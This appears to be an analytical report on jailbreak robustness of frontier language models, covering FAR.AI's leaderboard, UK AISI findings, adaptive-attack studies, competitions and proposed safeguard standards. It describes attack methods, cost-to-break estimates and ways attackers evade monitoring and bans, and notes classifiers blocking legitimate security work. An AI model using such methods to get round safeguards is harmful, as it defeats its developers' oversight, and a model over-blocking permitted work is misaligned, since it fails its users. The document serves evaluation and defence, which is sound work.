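*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared the flagship models of four companies for FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group. The testers wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half asked for technical information with few harmless uses, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half openly stated a harmful purpose. Without a jailbreak, the models almost never complied, even when the testers repeated each request ten times. Grok 4.5 did worst, answering 15 of the 360.

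The attacks combined 67 known techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. These techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced attacker had put together. They first tried each combination on 8 requests per domain and dropped it if it failed on more than half. They tested the rest on 24 new requests and then on all 72. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of a domain's requests.

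| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The expert's experience made a large difference. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 2%. The expert did not tailor the combinations to any model, so an attacker who tailored them could probably do better.

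Timm and colleagues also recorded how often each company's system blocked a plain request before the model wrote anything, a sign of a filter separate from the model. In biology, all four systems blocked at least 81% of plain requests, and none had a universal jailbreak. For cyberattacks, Gemini and Grok blocked none, and both had universal jailbreaks. But these filters don't explain all the results. In chemistry, Grok blocked 39% of plain requests and still had a universal jailbreak, while GPT-5.6 Sol blocked almost none and had no universal jailbreak. OpenAI's other safeguards, including the model's own training, must have stopped the chemistry attacks on Sol.

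The biology result is also less certain than the others because of the grading. An answer counted as a success only if three automated graders agreed. Compared with human reviewers, they wrongly counted 2% of failures as successes but missed 24% of real successes. If they missed successes at that rate for every attack, an attack would have to work about 98% of the time to reach a measured 75%. In biology they missed 33%, so even an attack that always worked would score about 67% on average and not count as universal. The misses were probably uneven, since ten attacks on the older Grok 4.3 did reach 75% in biology. Grading errors are less likely to explain the results for Claude and GPT, because human reviewers read 100 answers from an earlier model of each family and found no successful jailbreaks.

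The graders checked whether answers were specific and relevant, not whether they were correct. Anthropic's tests on Claude Opus 4 showed that some jailbreaks make a model less capable, but Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models improve.

### What the dollar figures measure

The $58 and $278 in the table are simple averages, FAR.AI's total spending on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This treats ten versions of one idea as ten discoveries. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak:

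cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination

They raised the cost estimate when the successful combinations resembled one another. They assumed that an attacker would try each combination on 8 requests and test the promising ones on 103. Outside biology, the estimated cost per domain was $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes both models as breaking for under $300, but for Gemini this is true only by the simple average. An attacker who skipped the 8-request test would pay between $719 and $6,200. The order of the models stayed the same under every set of assumptions Timm and colleagues tried.

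The $14,200 is inferred from failed attempts rather than measured, because nobody found a working jailbreak. If a share p of all combinations would work, the chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.003. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about one combination in 330 works, and searching through that many would cost roughly $14,200. The same figure applies to biology on Grok and Gemini. If FAR.AI had tried 10,000 combinations without success, the estimate would have been about ten times higher, even with the same safeguards.

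The estimate also assumes that the attacker has FAR.AI's software and picks from its 67 techniques at random. It does not cover the cost of a different method.

### Old attacks and new ones

FAR.AI left out all attacks that adapt to the target's replies to find a weakness, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. The combinations were often new, but the testers fixed them in advance, so the leaderboard is a static test. FAR.AI calls it "a floor, not a clean bill of health". A failure is still informative, but a pass shows only that the model withstands these attacks.

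A company could also improve its score by training its filters on the published techniques, as developers of image defenses trained networks on weak attacks. FAR.AI has kept some attacks secret and plans to update the test, which makes this harder.

Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) show how much a static test can miss. FAR.AI's test found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. But The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI researchers had needed only six hours to develop one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI gave them. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, and AISI could not verify the final version. At an assumed $300 an hour for an expert's time, six hours would cost $1,800, about an eighth of FAR.AI's minimum estimate for models in which it found no universal jailbreak.

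According to the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card, the institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before its release, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and fixed the attacks the institute reported, so FAR.AI tested a repaired system. The institute expected further testing to uncover similar attacks.

Safeguards have nevertheless improved. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested by its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. The later GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 results were also measured in hours, but they concern cyberattacks, so they can't show whether progress has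 slowed.

The protection also covers few subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a researcher from the institute described a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Such times depend on the testers' skill and on what they know about a company's earlier safeguards.

In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues) reported that an automated black-box attack had produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

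### Three Claude models under adaptive attack

FAR.AI and the UK institute used different requests and standards of success in their tests. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, ran static and adaptive attacks on the same models with the same requests. The study covers Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1, and uses 7,826 harmful requests on subjects including hate speech, fraud and cyberattacks. An open model without safety training ran the attacks with no human help and received only the text of each reply.

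| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One rewritten request, no feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Adaptive search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

The difference between static and adaptive attacks is large, but the percentages exaggerate it. Franco counted the six static attacks on each request as six attempts, but a whole adaptive search as one. The 80 static successes against Opus 4.8 could have affected at most 1.0% of the requests, and the 17 against Fable 5 at most 0.2%. The adaptive search therefore succeeded on at least 8 times as many requests for Opus 4.8 and at least 23 times as many for Fable 5. A developer who ran only the static attacks would have missed nearly all of these weaknesses.

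The figures also depend on the judges and the voting rule. A fast automated judge first picked out likely successes. Five models from different companies then reviewed them, and an answer counted only if at least four rated it harmful. The strictest judge rated 20% of the candidates harmful, and the most lenient 67%. The first version of the study, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), used a majority of three judges, one of which rated almost everything harmful. It gave a success rate of about 11% for the adaptive search on Opus 4.8, compared with 8.5% under the new rule.

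Across the adaptive search and the single rewritten request combined, attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time against Fable 5.1, 5.8% against Opus 4.8 and 2.7% against Fable 5. Fable 5 has the lowest rate however many of the five judges must agree. If one vote is enough, Opus 4.8 does slightly worse than Fable 5.1 (10.4% against 9.9%), but if all five must agree, the rate is 1.4% for Opus 4.8 and 4.1% for Fable 5.1. No one has checked a large sample by hand, and the panel can't recover successful attacks that the first judge missed.

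A second problem is that Franco tested the newest model, Fable 5.1, some months after the other two and with a newer attacking model, so the higher success rate may partly reflect a better attacker. Franco argues that a better attacker should have improved all the attacks about equally, whereas the success rate from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 rose 18-fold for the single rewritten request and less than twofold for the adaptive search. But a better attacker might well help most with the single request, because success there depends more on writing a good first request. Running the new attacker on Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done this.

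The models also differed in how often they replied. Opus 4.8 replied to 91% of the attacks, Fable 5.1 to 76% and Fable 5 to 56%. Among attacks that got a reply, the adaptive search succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 12.1% on Fable 5.1 and 9.7% on Fable 5. Fable 5's advantage against the search therefore came almost entirely from returning blanks instead of replies. It remained much stronger than the other two against single rewritten requests.

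A separate classifier may have caused those blank replies. Franco states that the study did not model output filters or monitoring, but the attacks went through a hosted service. FAR.AI found that Anthropic's system blocked every plain harmful request to Fable 5 before the model answered. Anthropic reports that when its classifiers detect cyber use, Fable 5 falls back to Opus 4.8. If that had happened in Franco's test, the two models should have had similar results on cybersecurity, but attacks succeeded on 9.2% of attempts for Opus 4.8 and 0.3% for Fable 5. Blocking without a fallback fits these figures better, although Fable 5's own training could also explain them.

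Most of the requests concern subjects that Anthropic's strictest classifiers do not cover, so the 5.0% to 8.8% figures mainly reflect the models' training, not the failure rate of the classifiers for weapons.

### Thousands of attackers

Gray Swan, a security startup, gets its attacks from public competitions with cash prizes. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. That chance is 1.4% for chemical and 2.9% for biological weapons with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, and 5.7% and 6.2% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

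Attackers can try repeatedly, and if attempts were independent, a 1.4% chance of success per attempt would become about a 50% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. Gray Swan reuses the same attacks on each new model, so this benchmark is also a static test.

The competitions are adaptive. In one held from November 16 to 27, 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded at all, and they averaged 133 successes each. The success rate per attempt therefore combines results from a few people who know how to break a model and many who don't.

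### Protections beyond the classifier

Researchers could usually download or rebuild an image defense and attack it in private as often as they liked. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also limit, monitor, or block its users. By Kerckhoffs's principle, these protections should still work when attackers know about them.

A query limit meets this condition, since knowing the limit does not give anyone more queries. It would stop searches that need hundreds of thousands of attempts. But Nasr and colleagues typically needed only a few dozen queries to get past a detector, and about half of the adaptive successes against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came in the first of three rounds. A limit low enough to prevent these attacks would make the service useless to ordinary customers, and an attacker can also open more accounts.

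Account bans make it harder to search for a working attack. If an attack requires 10,000 blocked requests and the company closes each account after 50, the attacker needs 200 accounts. The company can publish a rule based on blocked requests, because an attacker who is still searching can hardly avoid being blocked. A rule based on suspicious wording is weaker, since anyone who learns it can change the wording. The best evidence for bans is still OpenAI's 2025 test, but its participants were not trying to avoid being banned.

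Monitoring across many queries can reveal an attack that looks harmless one message at a time. Glukhov and colleagues described one such attack, in which the attacker assembles a forbidden answer from permitted parts. OpenAI runs automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations, and Anthropic reviews traffic after the fact. An attacker who knows about the monitoring can spread the parts over several accounts or companies. The outside tests don't show how much monitoring helps, because Franco did not model it and FAR.AI's cost formula has no term for accounts that a company closes.

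A patch for one attack may leave related attacks working, so a fast repair may not restore security the way replacing a leaked cryptographic key does. Carlini broke every repaired version of the image defense Sabre, and the UK institute's repeated success against GPT-5.6 suggests that repairs to language-model safeguards can have the same weakness. OpenAI retests a patched system with the reported jailbreak, which confirms only that the patch stops that jailbreak.

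Companies also have to learn about an attack before they can fix it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that companies can usually fix the jailbreaks they hear about, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report them. Anthropic has opened a reporting program for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, but criminals have no reason to report the ones they find.

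Identity checks fit Kerckhoffs's principle best. A verified account works like a key, because the company can cancel it and an attacker can't deduce it by querying the model. OpenAI reserves its most sensitive cyber and biological capabilities for approved defenders. Anthropic blocks risky but legitimate security work, such as writing exploits for an authorized test, until it can better restrict access to people it trusts. Identity checks could help when a classifier can't judge a request's purpose from its text. They fail if someone steals an account or an approved user turns malicious, and the outside tests covered neither case.

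All these protections apply only on the company's own service. Timm and colleagues warn that if one model refuses an attacker, the attacker can try another, and that people who run an open-weight model on their own computers face no bans or identity checks.

### Proposals for a common test

A dispute over Fable 5 showed what can happen without agreed standards. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone to comply. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports Anthropic's statement that officials had given only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes the officials as improvising.

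When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it published a draft scale that rates the severity of cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can use it and how easily they can find it. For example, a jailbreak that let a model discover the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in December 2021, before anyone knew of the flaw. Today it would score 0, because every scanner detects it.

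A jailbreak gets no points for ease of discovery if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential. This fits poorly with Kerckhoffs's principle, since someone else may find the same jailbreak. Anthropic can raise a score above the calculated level but not lower it, which reduces the risk of underrating such cases.

Under FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, which applies to the whole system, no known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques should reliably produce detailed help with weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI chose requirements that companies can meet with defenses already in use elsewhere. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, had until recently doubted that effective defenses against such misuse were possible.

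MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks, proposes a "Resilience Gap", the drop in the share of safe answers when testers apply publicly known jailbreaks. The gap can mislead if reported alone. A system that falls from 99% safe answers to 80% has a gap of 19 points, while one that falls from 70% to 65% has a gap of 5 points but is less safe both with and without the jailbreaks. The test is also static, since the jailbreaks are already public.

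The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) made a broader proposal in June 2026, in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. Developers would report how easily people can bypass their safeguards, how capable the model remains afterward, and how often the safeguards block harmless requests. They would report separately for each way they offer a model, because protections may differ between customers, and repeat the assessment when someone finds a new weakness. GovAI sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine these results with access controls and monitoring to show which kinds of attacker a system can withstand.

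FAR.AI's standard doesn't require reporting of false alarms, and GovAI's requirement would fill that gap. Anthropic gave Fable 5's cyber classifiers a larger "safety margin" than those of earlier models, so they block more harmless security work to avoid missing attacks. This may partly explain Fable 5's perfect score, but the leaderboard doesn't measure how much legitimate work the classifiers block. GovAI's standard covers more of what determines whether a deployed system is safe, but it is less specific than FAR.AI's about the attacks and the pass mark.

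Evaluators could also report results for several attack budgets. Suppose attacks on one guard wrapper succeed 2% of the time after 10 attempts and 60% after 10,000, while attacks on another succeed 5% of the time after 10 attempts and 8% after 10,000. The first wrapper looks better in a short test but is far weaker against a determined attacker. OpenAI already considers the attacker's budget when it tests GPT-5.6 without its production classifiers. It warns that results vary more at high budgets, where both the model and the automated grader must avoid mistakes in every scenario. Stating the budget would also make FAR.AI's $14,200 easier to interpret, if evaluators also named the attack.
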